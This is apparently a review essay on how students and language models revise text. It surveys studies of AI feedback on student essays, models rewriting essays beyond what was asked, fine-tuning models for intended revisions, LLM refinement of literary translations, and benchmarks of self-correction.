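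In *Generative AI offers more, but students revise less*, 70 graduate students revised argumentative essays after receiving comments from a teacher or from a model given one of two prompts. The step-by-step prompt produced the highest-rated comments, but students who received them didn't improve their essays significantly more than students who received a teacher's comments. With about 23 students in each group, a difference would have to be around 0.6 standard deviations to reach significance, so a modest advantage for either could easily have gone undetected.

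These trials scored the drafts but didn't sort the changes into surface and content. Bühler and colleagues came closer by scoring content and language separately. In a year of submissions to a free German website that gives students comments from a GPT-3 model, they found 2,800 texts that students had resubmitted at least once, and they used another model to score them on a five-point scale. After a single revision, content had improved by 0.058 points and language by 0.036. The largest gain across all revisions was in conclusions, at 0.138 points, compared with 0.068 for spelling and punctuation.

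The students who came back did more than polish their texts, but they didn't improve them much. The overall score rose for 19 per cent of the texts, fell for 13 per cent and stayed the same for the rest. Weak first drafts gained the most, though some of that is expected because an unusually low score tends to be followed by a higher one. The method may also have missed the deepest revisions. The website didn't record who its users were, so Bühler and colleagues matched drafts by similar wording, and a student who rewrote an essay from scratch would have looked like a new writer.

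### What students do with the comments

Many students never revise. Jansen, Horbach and Meyer (2025), in *Feedback from Generative AI*, studied 14,236 students in 655 classes who received comments from GPT-4 and a prompt to revise, and found that 48 per cent changed nothing. This problem predates language models. Bühler and colleagues cite a 2004 study of Criterion, an older program used in American schools, in which 71 per cent of students submitted their essay only once.

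Students who do revise may not improve their work. Bühler and colleagues also report on 937 German students in grades seven to nine who received automated comments and instructions to revise. A fifth made no changes and 47 per cent made changes that didn't improve their performance, which leaves about a third who did better. *Stop perfecting the feedback, start supporting the uptake* (2026), an opinion article about AI in writing lessons, argues that helping students use comments now matters more than improving the comments. The trial with 70 graduate students is consistent with this but was too small to be conclusive.

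A model in a critique-and-revise loop always produces a new draft, but that draft may be no better either.

Counting a student's edits doesn't reveal much about how the student used the comments. Tian, Potter and colleagues (2026), in *From Granular Revision Operations to Meaningful Revision Units*, analysed 113 undergraduates' revisions of a personal narrative after AI-generated comments. Software found 1,015 replacements, 646 insertions, 405 deletions and one move. Like Sommers's freshmen, these students hardly ever reordered anything, but they had only 20 minutes, and a story often has a natural order already. The software could also count one decision several times. For example, it might record changing "in a week" to "in a few weeks" as both an insertion and a replacement.

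The eRevise+RF essays show more clearly how a revision can differ from what the comment recommended. The messages recommended evidence, detail or explanation and never spelling, yet more than a fifth of the students' changes were surface changes. Even a content change could fail to address the message. After a message recommending more evidence, one student corrected a typing mistake, deleted a point about schools and added one about farming. The new passage was more detailed, but the essay still covered only two topics. After another message, the student added a point about the hospital.

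## The same 86 essays revised by students and by language models

A fair comparison between a person's revision and a model's requires both to start from the same draft and the same comments. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using 86 essays that students had revised before ChatGPT existed. The researchers gave three language models the first drafts and the comments each student had received from a human expert, then measured how far each new version moved from the original. The study covered a single round of revision.

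The essays come from the ArgRewrite-v2 collection, which Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues (2022) describe in *ArgRewrite V.2*. They recruited the writers at two universities in Pittsburgh. Fifty were undergraduates, 24 were graduate students, and most of the rest were postdocs and lecturers. The writers read an article about self-driving cars and had about an hour to write a newspaper opinion piece for or against them. A few days later, an expert sent each writer a short list of the draft's strengths and weaknesses. One writer learned that the essay had an unclear stance, an inconsistent order of ideas and no rebuttal, all faults that call for global revision.

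Abdulhai and colleagues date the essays to 2021, but the writers probably finished them earlier, because *Effective Interfaces for Student-Driven Revision Sessions for Argumentative Writing* (Afrin, Kashefi and colleagues, 2021) analyzed them and was published by May of that year.

Between the first and second drafts, the writers made more content changes (997) than surface changes (630), counted by sentence. Only 22 of all these changes concerned a rebuttal, and only 52 reorganised anything. The average essay grew from 516 to 568 words.

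### What the five instructions asked for

The models were GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. Each revised every essay under five instructions:

| Name of the instruction | What it told the model to do |
|---|---|
| General | "Revise the essay." |
| Minimal | "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." |
| Grammar | "Revise this essay for grammar." |
| Completion | "The text is only the first paragraph. Finish the rest of the essay." |
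| Expansion | "Expand on the ideas in the following draft with more detail and depth." |

The instructions' names don't always match their wording. The minimal-edits instruction was to rewrite the essay at the same length, which doesn't require minimal edits. The completion instruction told the models that a finished essay was only an opening paragraph, which made large additions almost inevitable. Only the grammar instruction limited the kind of change a model should make. But in the main comparison, the model also received the expert's comments, in which the expert might ask for a clearer thesis or a rebuttal.

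### Measuring the changes

Abdulhai and colleagues used several measures, two of which matter most here. For the first, a program converts each essay into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content have similar lists. The distance between the embeddings of two drafts gives a rough estimate of how much the essay changed overall. The estimate is rough because embeddings also reflect style. A formal paraphrase of the library paragraph might change its embedding more than adding "not" to the first sentence, which might hardly change it.

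The other measure, Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares how often each word occurs in two texts. It is zero if every word makes up the same share of both, and highest if they have no words in common. For example, "the library should open" and "the library must open" differ in one word out of four, which gives a divergence of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some software reports the square root instead (0.5 here), so it is safer to compare the study's figures with each other than to read them as the share of words replaced. The measure also tracks the extent of editing much better than its depth. It ignores word order, so a writer could put the paragraphs in reverse order and still score zero.

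### How far the essays moved

Most of the writers' revisions had a vocabulary divergence of 0.2 to 0.3. With the general instruction and the expert's comments, Claude Haiku averaged 0.476, and GPT-5 mini reached nearly three times the human level. The writers' revisions also changed the essays' embeddings less than the models' revisions did.

These are the average figures for three of the other combinations, all with the expert's comments:

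| Measure | Instruction | Claude Haiku | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in embedding | Minimal | 0.225 | 0.312 | 0.294 |
| Shift in embedding | Expansion | 0.199 | 0.354 | 0.383 |
| Vocabulary divergence | Minimal | 0.570 | 0.576 | 0.616 |
| Vocabulary divergence | Completion | 0.441 | 0.460 | 0.573 |

Abdulhai and colleagues find it concerning that the models changed so much even when asked for minimal edits. But the models replaced more of the vocabulary under the supposedly minimal instruction than when told to finish the essay, and Claude Haiku's versions moved further under it than when the model was told to expand the essay. Most likely, the models rewrote the essays because the instruction told them to. These results can't show what a model would do if asked to change as little as possible.

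The grammar results are more informative because Abdulhai and colleagues also ran this instruction without the expert's comments. The average shift was then only 0.010 to 0.013 (measured with a different embedding program, so these figures aren't comparable with the table). Adding the comments roughly tripled it, to 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini, so most of the shift in these "grammar" edits seems to come from the comments.

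One of the published essays, about distracted drivers, shows how this could happen. GPT-5 mini's grammar edit added that people worry about hacking, software failures and lost jobs. The student's revision also added reasons for opposing self-driving cars, which suggests the expert had asked for them. The model had received two conflicting requests and acted on both.

### The shared direction

To see which way the essays moved, Abdulhai and colleagues reduced the essays' embeddings to two dimensions and drew an arrow from each first draft to its revision. The arrows for the students' revisions were short and pointed in many directions, while those for the models' revisions were longer and mostly pointed the same way, into an area with no human essays. This happened with all three models, although Claude Haiku moved the essays least.

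Some of these changes moved the essays towards the models' own style. Given the general instruction, the models used 40 to 60 per cent fewer pronouns and 57 to 90 per cent more adjectives, while the writers' revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5 per cent. The models also removed anecdotes, colloquial phrases and, in one essay, a joke about *Back to the Future*.

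The content converged too, at least in the three essays for which Abdulhai and colleagues publish GPT-5 mini's versions under all five instructions. One student was wary of self-driving cars, one opposed them and one supported them. In all three general revisions, the model recommended introducing the cars gradually or in controlled settings. None of the students had proposed this in either draft.

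Abdulhai and colleagues go further and describe the shared direction as a move towards supporting self-driving cars. They give striking examples but don't report how many essays changed sides. All five of GPT-5 mini's versions of the sceptical essay still oppose rapid, widespread adoption.

### One grammar edit, change by change

In another published example, a student argued that phasing in self-driving cars would cause "lingering tension" and that America might not be ready for them. The passage contains no grammatical mistakes, so a model asked to correct the grammar could have returned it untouched. Claude Haiku made these changes:

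| Student's wording | Claude Haiku's wording | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| "lingering tension" | "tension and last until production costs are reduced" | Meaning: adds a claim about costs |
| "perks" and "cons" | "benefits" and "drawbacks" | Surface: replaces informal words with synonyms |
| "persistent" | (deleted) | Meaning: the problems may now be temporary |
| The perks don't outweigh the cons | The drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits | Meaning: reverses the comparison |
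| "perhaps America is not ready" | "America is not ready" | Meaning: makes a tentative claim definite |
| (nothing) | "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages" | Meaning: adds a condition for going ahead |

The reversed comparison is the most damaging change. The student argued that America might not be ready because the advantages were too small. In the new version, America isn't ready even though the disadvantages are no greater than the advantages, so the reason now counts against the conclusion. This is a macrostructure change because a summary would have to describe a different argument, even though the edit mostly swaps two nouns. The last addition is borderline. The student had already written "at this time", so a reader could infer that the objection might not be permanent, but not what would have to change.

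This passage shows how a revision can read smoothly and still spoil an argument. Abdulhai and colleagues chose it as an illustration, so we can't infer from it how often a grammar edit goes this wrong.

### Changing too much

Language models' weakness in revision seems to differ from that of Sommers's students, who changed words but left the argument alone. The models replaced much of the wording and sometimes made unrequested changes to the meaning, even when asked only to correct grammar.

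These changes don't make the models deep revisers like experts, who make macrostructure changes to repair faults in an argument. Claude Haiku's reversed comparison repaired nothing, and a writer who deliberately reversed the main reason would normally have reconsidered the conclusion too, so the change looks more like an accident of rewording. It is closer to Kobayashi's explanation of large changes by weaker writers, who reworded whole passages they couldn't repair, than to Faigley and Witte's account of experts.

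The criticism that language models only polish the surface therefore needs some refinement. A reviser can fail by leaving a large fault in place or by altering something that was sound, and a model can do both in one revision.

### How fair is the comparison?

The human revisions are a modest standard, since students are known to revise too little. Two experienced instructors scored every draft on ten criteria, for a total between 10 and 40. Based on the averages that Afrin and colleagues report, the total rose only from about 23.7 on the first draft to 24.9 on the second. A model that changed an essay more than its author did may therefore have improved it more.

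Abdulhai and colleagues didn't have the models' versions scored in the same way, so the experiment can't settle this. The models might have done well, because essays score higher under the guide for a clear thesis, a developed rebuttal and precise wording, and lower for language that is "overly informal". By that standard, some of the formality the models added was an improvement, even if the essays lost their authors' voices.

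More or deeper changes don't guarantee a better essay either. When the same people revised again in a lab, the group with the highest share of content changes had the smallest average gain in score, though the differences between the groups' gains were small enough to be due to chance.

The students were also revising their own work, so a better comparison for a model would be an editor revising a stranger's essay with the same instructions. Like Faigley and Witte's experts, such an editor might have changed the essays more deeply than the students did.

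All three models were among the smaller and cheaper ones their developers offered, and much stronger ones are now available. Claude Haiku's smaller shifts show that the amount of change depends partly on the model, so the exact figures will soon be out of date.

Even a better model would face the hardest problem, which is that it can't consult the author's intention. One student began the first draft with a crash that had injured some friends, then weighed the arguments and ended up wary of self-driving cars. In the second draft, the student clearly opposed popularising them. GPT-5 mini's general revision also took a clearer position, but the opposite one: "I support the continued development and careful integration of self-driving technology". Either position could have developed from the first draft. The student may not have settled on one until the revision, and a model working alone can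 only guess which one the student would choose.

Abdulhai and colleagues think a model should aim for the text the person would have written with enough time and effort. The student's second draft is a good benchmark for that, even if it isn't a very good essay, but it is a poor benchmark for judging which version readers would find more convincing.

### When people choose how much to use a model

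The same paper reports an experiment with 100 American adults who wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Abdulhai and colleagues randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini, and 27 of these used it heavily to generate text. The share of essays that took a neutral position was 68.9 per cent higher among these heavy users than among people with no access. The heavy users felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the other participants were with theirs. People who used the model only lightly, for information or advice, wrote essays much like those written without it. However, the participants chose how heavily to use the model, and people with weak opinions about money may have been more willing to let it write for them, so the experiment can't establish that heavy use made the essays neutral.

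### Training a model to follow a stated intention

One remedy for unwanted changes is to tell the model what kind of change the writer wants and train it to make only that kind. Liu and Litman (2026), in *Intention-Adaptive LLM Fine-Tuning for Text Revision Generation*, tried this with three fairly small models. They first trained each model to recognise the purpose of a human edit from the text before and after it. They then built on that training to teach the model to produce a revision from the original text and a given purpose, such as clarity or a change of meaning. In both stages, they adjusted only the parts of the model that seemed to matter most, because large collections of labelled revisions are rare.

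The main test used single sentences from Wikipedia, scientific papers and news articles. Liu and Litman scored the models' revisions by how closely the wording matched a human editor's, averaging three measures on which higher is better. These are the results for Llama 3.1, which did best on this test after training:

| Purpose of the revision | Prompt with one example | After training |
|---|---|---|
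| Fluency | 63.6 | 74.7 |
| Coherence | 44.9 | 64.7 |
| Clarity | 38.0 | 58.5 |
| Style | 26.2 | 54.9 |
| Change of meaning | 35.7 | 45.5 |

Training brought the models' revisions closer to the human versions for every purpose. Without that training, the models departed from the human versions, as the models in the self-driving car experiment departed from what the students wrote. The prompted Llama model scored 28 on one of the three measures, which penalises departures from the human version. Copying the original sentence unchanged would have scored 69.

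But Liu and Litman found that the trained models tended to make the opposite mistake, revising more conservatively than people. In a news report about a factory fire, the trained Llama model corrected the misspelling "facory" but left several awkward phrases that the human editor had improved. Where one editor had added the implications of a scientific finding, the model made only a superficial change. Training reduced the unwanted rewriting, but the trained models' revisions look rather like those of Sommers's freshmen.

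The models did worst with argumentative essays by children in grades four to eight. The trained Llama model averaged 39.2, and returning every essay unchanged would have scored 38.1. Those averages understate what the model did, because two drafts of an essay share most of their wording and one of the measures heavily rewards unchanged text. Still, the model sometimes made only minimal changes when the instructions called for new evidence and explanations. Liu and Litman suspect that it had trouble determining which sentences needed revision and whether to add, delete or modify text.

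The low scores for changes of meaning are harder to interpret. A misspelling usually has one correction, but a writer could add many different things to a paragraph, so a model can add something sensible that doesn't match the human version. Sometimes the model also lacks the necessary facts. One human editor added that an exhibition had opened on 15 May, and no model could have inferred that date from an instruction to change the meaning.

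## What improves when models revise literary translations

A revised translation can be checked against the source text, which determines what the translation should mean. A model revising a student's essay can't check its version against what the student meant in the same way. A reader who knows both languages can score whether the translation's meaning is right (accuracy) separately from whether it reads naturally (fluency). If a revision only makes the translation smoother, its fluency score will rise but its accuracy score won't.

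Accuracy and naturalness can conflict in translation. Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, give the example of the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". "My teacher is nice" sounds natural but doesn't show that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" does but sounds odd. The researchers prove that a system near the best achievable balance can improve one quality only by giving up some of the other, while a system further from that limit can improve both.

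Translation tests only part of revision, because the source text determines the content and its order. A reviser who changes the argument has made a mistake. Changes in meaning are useful only when they correct the draft, such as by fixing a mistranslation or restoring an omission.

### The experiment and its scoring

In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had nine models translate the literary texts from WMT24, the 2024 round of an annual machine translation contest. The models translated from English into Czech, German, Spanish, Japanese, Russian and Chinese, and from Japanese into Chinese. Each model then revised its own translation up to four times, with no outside information about what was wrong.

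The models worked on one segment (usually a sentence), one paragraph (about 200 words) or one document (about 2,000 words) at a time. In every case, the reviser could see the full source and the full draft. Most models produced their best drafts when they translated a whole document at once, so all the results below start from whole-document drafts.

Most of the scores come from a model judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which marked each error as minor, major or critical. A minor error loses 1 point, a major error 3 and a critical error 5. The score is 100 minus the points lost per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). For example, a 2,000-token chapter with twenty minor errors, five major ones and one critical one loses 40 points, or 20 per thousand tokens, so it scores 80. A three-point gain is equivalent to one fewer major error, or three fewer minor ones, per thousand tokens.

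The judge used a procedure from Domhan and Zhu's *Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025). They found that models flag far fewer errors in a long translation than in the same translation cut into pieces, so they show the judge the whole document but have it assess one sentence at a time. They point out that this method can't penalise a translation for leaving out an entire sentence. Tan and colleagues also compared the length of each translation with its source and found no suspicious differences. That rules out large omissions, but both checks could have missed a single omitted sentence.

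### More fluent, but hardly more accurate

Across the models and languages, most of the gains were in fluency, and the changes in accuracy were smaller and less consistent. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, was typical. After four rounds of segment-by-segment revision, its fluency score rose from 93.4 to 96.0 and its combined score for style and terminology rose from 96.6 to 97.8, while its accuracy score fell from 95.7 to 95.5.

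With accuracy already at 95.7, there might seem to have been little left to correct. The human ratings suggest otherwise. Professional raters marked errors in more than a million words of translation, without knowing which system had produced each version. These are the results for four models after revision with a general instruction to improve the translation:

| Model | Accuracy before revision | Change in accuracy | Change in fluency | Change in style and terminology |
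|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.8 | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.9 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.8 | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.5 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 |

The raters took 27 points off DeepSeek-V3's drafts for accuracy (mistakes of meaning), 18 for style and terminology, and 9 for fluency. Revision slightly increased the mistakes of meaning. Only GPT-OSS-120B, which had the least accurate drafts, produced more accurate translations after revision.

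The raters also disagreed with the model judge about which qualities improved most. For three of the four models, they saw the largest gains in style and terminology, and much smaller gains in fluency. Part of this disagreement may come from how errors were classified, since the judge's instructions listed the wrong register (wording that is too formal or informal) under fluency, while the raters' guidelines listed it under style. Under either classification, the revisions mainly improved how the translations read. The raters' overall impression, scored separately from 0 to 100, rose by 1.3 to 3.7 points.

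In a smaller study, professional translators compared DeepSeek-V3's drafts and revisions side by side, in passages of 200 to 300 words. They judged the revision more fluent in 78 of 102 comparisons, or about three-quarters, and the draft more fluent in 2. They called the other 22 a tie.

For accuracy, the translators chose the revision in 51 of the 67 comparisons that weren't ties, but nearly all of that margin came from Spanish, where the revision won 37 out of 40. In German it won 14 out of 27, which is about what chance would give. The revisions into Spanish may have been more accurate, or the translators may have assumed that smoother passages were more accurate. The error marking is better evidence on accuracy because it covered all seven language pairs and required raters to point to each mistake.

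### What asking for accuracy gained and cost

The general instruction didn't mention accuracy, so perhaps the models just needed to be told what to look for. Tan and colleagues tried several more specific instructions. These are the changes in DeepSeek-V3's scores after four rounds, according to the model judge:

| Instruction | Overall | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
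| Produce a better version | +3.6 | −0.2 | +2.6 | +1.2 |
| Fix only accuracy errors | +2.3 | +1.0 | +1.3 | 0.0 |
| Fix only fluency errors | +2.0 | +0.2 | +1.6 | +0.3 |
| List the errors, then revise | +3.5 | +0.3 | +2.5 | +0.7 |
| Improve the text without seeing the source | −0.8 | −3.8 | +2.0 | +0.9 |

(For the fourth instruction, the paper's summary has accuracy falling by 0.4 and its full results have it rising by 0.3. The table follows the full results.)

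Asking for accuracy recovered nearly a quarter of the points DeepSeek-V3 had been losing for accuracy. But fluency improved only half as much as it did with the general instruction, and style and terminology did not improve, so the overall score rose by less. Some of this difference arose because the accuracy instruction told the model to leave everything else unchanged.

For all six models in the full results, the accuracy instruction produced a better accuracy score than the general one, but a smaller gain (or a larger loss) in fluency. With Qwen3-235B, the difference in fluency was so small that the overall result was about the same under both instructions. An instruction can therefore redirect a model's revision, as eight minutes of instruction redirected the freshmen's. But the human raters didn't assess revisions made with the accuracy instruction, so the evidence that it improved accuracy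 comes only from the model judge.

DeepSeek-V3's accuracy and fluency both rose under the accuracy instruction, so the drafts can't have been at the limit that Flamich and colleagues describe, where one quality can improve only if the other gets worse. A lack of room for improvement therefore doesn't explain why accuracy failed to rise under the general instruction.

In the last row of the table, DeepSeek-V3 revised without seeing the original. It still achieved most of its usual fluency gain, but its accuracy fell sharply despite instructions to keep the meaning. A reviser without the source can't tell a mistranslation from an unusual remark by the author, and may well edit out both.

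Tan and colleagues also tried a procedure modelled on human translators, in which the model researches difficult expressions, writes a draft, refines it and proofreads the result. Human raters judged these translations worse than the ordinary first drafts for all four models. In *Please Translate Again*, Wu, Aycock and Monz (2025) had already compared the same procedure with simply asking the model to translate the text again, using GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on eight language pairs. Simply asking again worked as well or better. Most of the benefit came from the first repetition, and later ones added little or occasionally did harm.

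### Sentence by sentence, or the whole document at once

How much a model changed depended heavily on how much text it had to revise at a time. The table gives the share of the draft's tokens that had changed after four rounds, and the change in the overall score, for six of the nine models:

| Model | Changed, by segment (%) | Gain, by segment | Changed, whole document (%) | Gain, whole document |
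|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.4 | +1.9 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.6 | +3.6 | 1.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 26.5 | +7.0 | 5.7 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.9 | +2.6 | 18.6 | +4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42.6 | +5.8 | 23.0 | +8.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.5 | +2.0 | 25.5 | +2.3 |

When the models revised one segment at a time, they typically changed between a quarter and two-fifths of the draft. When they revised a whole document at once, most changed less than 5 per cent of it and improved it little. Giving a model the whole text isn't enough to make it revise globally.

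Tan and colleagues therefore recommend translating by document and revising by segment, which was the most dependable combination. But the last three models in the table edited whole documents heavily, and all three gained at least as much from this as from revising by segment. Whole-document revision seems to be weak because many models hardly attempt it. GPT-5.2 is also the newest of the nine, so the recommendation may not hold for later models.

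More editing does not reliably make a translation more accurate. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B both changed at least a third of their drafts when revising segment by segment, but the human raters found that revision made one model's translations more accurate and the other's less accurate.

### Repairing faults or rewriting the text

When models revise their draft translations, they do not seem to target the words they were least confident about. Tan and colleagues tested this using the probability that DeepSeek-V3 gave each word when it wrote the draft, a rough measure of its confidence. The model changed about a fifth of the 43,631 words. If it had targeted doubtful words, a changed word would usually have had a lower probability than a kept one. This was true of 50.3 per cent of pairs of changed and kept words, where chance would give 50 per cent. The other models showed the same pattern.

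Human edits match a translation model's uncertainty a little more closely. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, tested how well such probabilities pick out the words that professional translators changed. In one collection, the simplest measure scored 0.23, slightly better than the 0.17 expected from random guessing. The models and the measure differ from those in the literary study.

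Low confidence is also a poor sign of error in literary text. A translator can choose among "said", "replied" and "answered", so each has a fairly low probability even when all are acceptable. A model can also give a wrong word a high probability. The result shows that low confidence didn't predict the edits, but a model might still have been finding real errors in some other way. Comparing the edits with the errors the human raters marked would test this more directly.

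Segment-by-segment revision made DeepSeek-V3's whole translations more probable as texts in the target language, by about 6 per cent per token, but about 16 per cent less probable as translations of the source. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that the model favours natural wording over faithfulness. The rise supports their view, but the fall was almost inevitable. The model had written the draft by taking the most likely next token at each step, given the source, so nearly any edit would have made it a less likely translation.

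The most persuasive evidence comes from an experiment in which a strong model, DeepSeek-V3, and a much weaker one, Qwen2.5-14B, revised each other's drafts. These are the overall scores:

| Who wrote the draft | Draft | After three rounds by DeepSeek-V3 | After three rounds by Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.7 | 89.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 | 88.3 | 66.1 |

The strong reviser brought the weak draft almost to the level of its own revised work. This result alone doesn't show how, since a good editor who repaired every fault would achieve the same. The weak reviser, Qwen2.5-14B, lowered the strong draft's score by about ten points, nearly all of them in the first round. An editor who corrected only the faults they found might miss many, but would do little damage to good sentences, so Qwen2.5-14B must have replaced a lot of sound wording with worse.

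Tan and colleagues conclude that revision moves a text towards the kind of text the reviser prefers to write, though the draft partly limits how far it moves. The weak model's revision of the strong draft was much better than anything it produced from its own draft. In another test, they had DeepSeek-V3 revise sixteen different drafts of each document, and the scores moved closer together as they rose. This fits their conclusion, although similar scores don't prove similar wording. The self-driving car essays also fit, since three different models moved them in much the same direction.

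This pull toward the model's usual style would explain why accuracy improves so little. Rewording a sentence probably brings it closer to that style, but it can leave an error in meaning unchanged, as human rewriting can.

### How professional translators edit

The experts who rewrote the coach's letter had first found enough problems to decide that it was worth rewriting, but the models in the translation study showed no sign of making such a judgement before they rewrote.

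DeepSeek-V3 didn't produce a reliable list of errors when asked for one before revising. It listed 1,921 errors in its own drafts, three times as many as the model judge found. Only 12 per cent of the judge's errors appeared in its list with the same category, the same severity and roughly the same location. The judge misses errors too, so some of the extra ones may have been real. Revising from this list improved the translations overall about as much as revising without it.

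Professional translators come closer to finding and fixing faults, though they miss many. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) planted 13 critical errors, such as a deleted "not" or two swapped numbers, in machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch, and had 24 professional translators correct the texts. Translators who worked from the plain text corrected 44 per cent of the planted errors. Those who saw highlights on words that might be wrong corrected 60 to 63 per cent.

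The translators without highlights also made far fewer changes than the models in the literary study usually did, counted by segment. They edited about 5 per cent of the Italian text and 14 per cent of the Dutch. In the passages that other professionals checked afterwards, mistranslations fell on average from 43 to 22 in Italian and from 59 to 43 in Dutch, so a small amount of editing corrected many of them. But each average covers only three translators, and the Italian groups with highlights ended up with between 12 and 41 mistranslations.

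The comparison is also uneven because the translators were correcting output from an older, weaker system, which left more obvious mistakes to find. They worked on medical abstracts and social media posts. A novel allows more choice of wording than a medical abstract, so there is more to polish. Models might divide their effort differently on a contract or a drug leaflet, where a wrong term matters more than a clumsy sentence.

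Models don't always edit more than people. *LangMark* (2025) tested models on correcting machine translations in several languages, and even the most active model made fewer changes than the human linguists. The hard part was often deciding whether a sentence needed an edit. *Confident but Wrong* (2026) compares two small models that corrected translations into Sinhala. One left 72 per cent of the sentences alone and succeeded only 4.0 per cent of the time. The other left 48 per cent alone but succeeded even less often, 2.5 per cent of the time, and 61 of its 104 edits were to punctuation.

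Some developers separate finding errors from fixing them. *Diagnose, Then Repair* (2026) describes a system that identifies errors in one stage and edits the translation in the next. For *North Small Translate* (2026), the company Cohere trained a translation model on two versions of the same repair task, one that provided only the source and the draft and one that also marked the faulty words.

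## How models revise with and without being told what is wrong

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems when nobody told them which answers were wrong. In a 2024 survey, Ryo Kamoi and colleagues argued that researchers had overstated self-correction by using impractical set-ups or unfair comparisons. Critics also objected that some reported gains depended on the answer key, as Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues recount in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026).

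Revision is much easier when an answer key is used to select which answers a model should change. Suppose a model gets 70 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right. If a program uses the key to return only the 30 wrong answers, the model can reach 100 by switching all of them, without detecting any mistakes itself. A model that has to decide for itself which answers to change may also switch some of the 70 correct ones.

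Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, helps explain why the results conflicted. Zhang had 29 downloadable models answer questions and then revise their answers without any new information. The net effect follows from a simple formula:

```
change in accuracy = (share wrong at first × share of those repaired)
                   − (share right at first × share of those spoiled)
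```

Two of Zhang's cases show how much the starting point matters:

| | Llama 3.1 8B, school maths problems | Llama 3.1 70B, reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first (%) | 17.4 | 89.3 |
| Wrong answers repaired (%) | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| Right answers spoiled (%) | 19.1 | 5.4 |
| Change in accuracy (points) | +25.5 | −1.1 |

Both models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The larger model changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but it had so many right answers that its accuracy fell. The smaller model's low initial score may partly reflect answers in the wrong format, since Zhang found that the method of extracting answers could affect the results. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task.

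Developers have largely responded by giving models outside help. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, almost every new system it covers bases its criticism on outside information, such as the results of running the code or retrieved documents, and papers on unaided self-correction have become rare.

Most of this evidence comes from questions with short answers and an answer key. People also ask chatbots to improve essays and explanations, which have no single right answer. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) estimated that about 10 per cent of 159,134 queries from real ChatGPT conversations asked for some kind of refinement. Its test includes longer answers and controls how much the model is told about the faults in its answer.

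### One law question and four kinds of help

RefineBench has 1,000 problems in 11 domains, including mathematics, law and the humanities. They come from sources such as the California bar exam and South Korean university essay tests. Each problem has a checklist with an average of 9.9 yes-or-no questions. For most problems, language models drafted the checklist from a reference answer and the researchers edited it. GPT-4.1 grades each answer against the checklist, and a problem counts as solved only if the answer satisfies every item.

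In one bar exam question, Steve agrees to sell Belle a lakeside plot with five hundred-year-old oak trees for $400,000. He then decides to sell it to Tim for $550,000 and plans to cut down the oaks. The contract also names the wrong access road. Examinees must say what Belle can seek from a court, both to get the land and to be compensated if she can't.

This problem's checklist has 15 items. Suppose that a model's first answer satisfies 12 of them but never mentions three points: that a court could reduce the price if Steve fells the trees, that delay or misconduct by Belle could defeat her claim, and that Steve might have defences against paying damages. The answer has covered 80 per cent of the items, but the problem counts as unsolved. What happens next depends on the condition:

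| Condition | What the model receives before it revises |
|---|---|
| Self-refinement | A request to stop if nothing is left to refine, and otherwise to keep refining |
| Guided refinement | The three missing points, reworded as requests |
| Partly guided refinement | Feedback that covers only 7 of the 15 items |
| Full checklist | All 15 questions, with no indication of which ones the answer fails |

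Lee and colleagues tested 34 models for five turns, meaning a first answer and up to four revisions.

### What four revisions achieved

These are the percentages of problems that six of the models solved:

| Model | First answer | After self-refinement | After guided refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 95.5 |
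| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score after self-refinement. No model gained more than 2.6 points this way, and 20 of the 34 scored lower than before. With guidance, Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7 to 81.7 in one revision. Small models such as Llama 3.1 8B benefited much less, so a model also needs some ability to act on the feedback.

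A problem counts as solved only when the answer satisfies every item, so an answer could improve without changing the score. Lee and colleagues also report the average share of items satisfied, and for most models self-refinement hardly raised that either. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share fell from 72.5 to 71.4 per cent. DeepSeek-R1's fell from 44.8 to 34.5 per cent, although the number of problems it solved barely changed.

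GPT-5 was an exception, rising from 53.4 to 58.6 per cent. Its unsolved first answers satisfied only about 36 per cent of their items on average, compared with 61 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro's. One possible reason is that some of GPT-5's answers hit the test's 10,000-token limit. If so, part of its gain came from finishing answers, and its guided score may understate what it could do.

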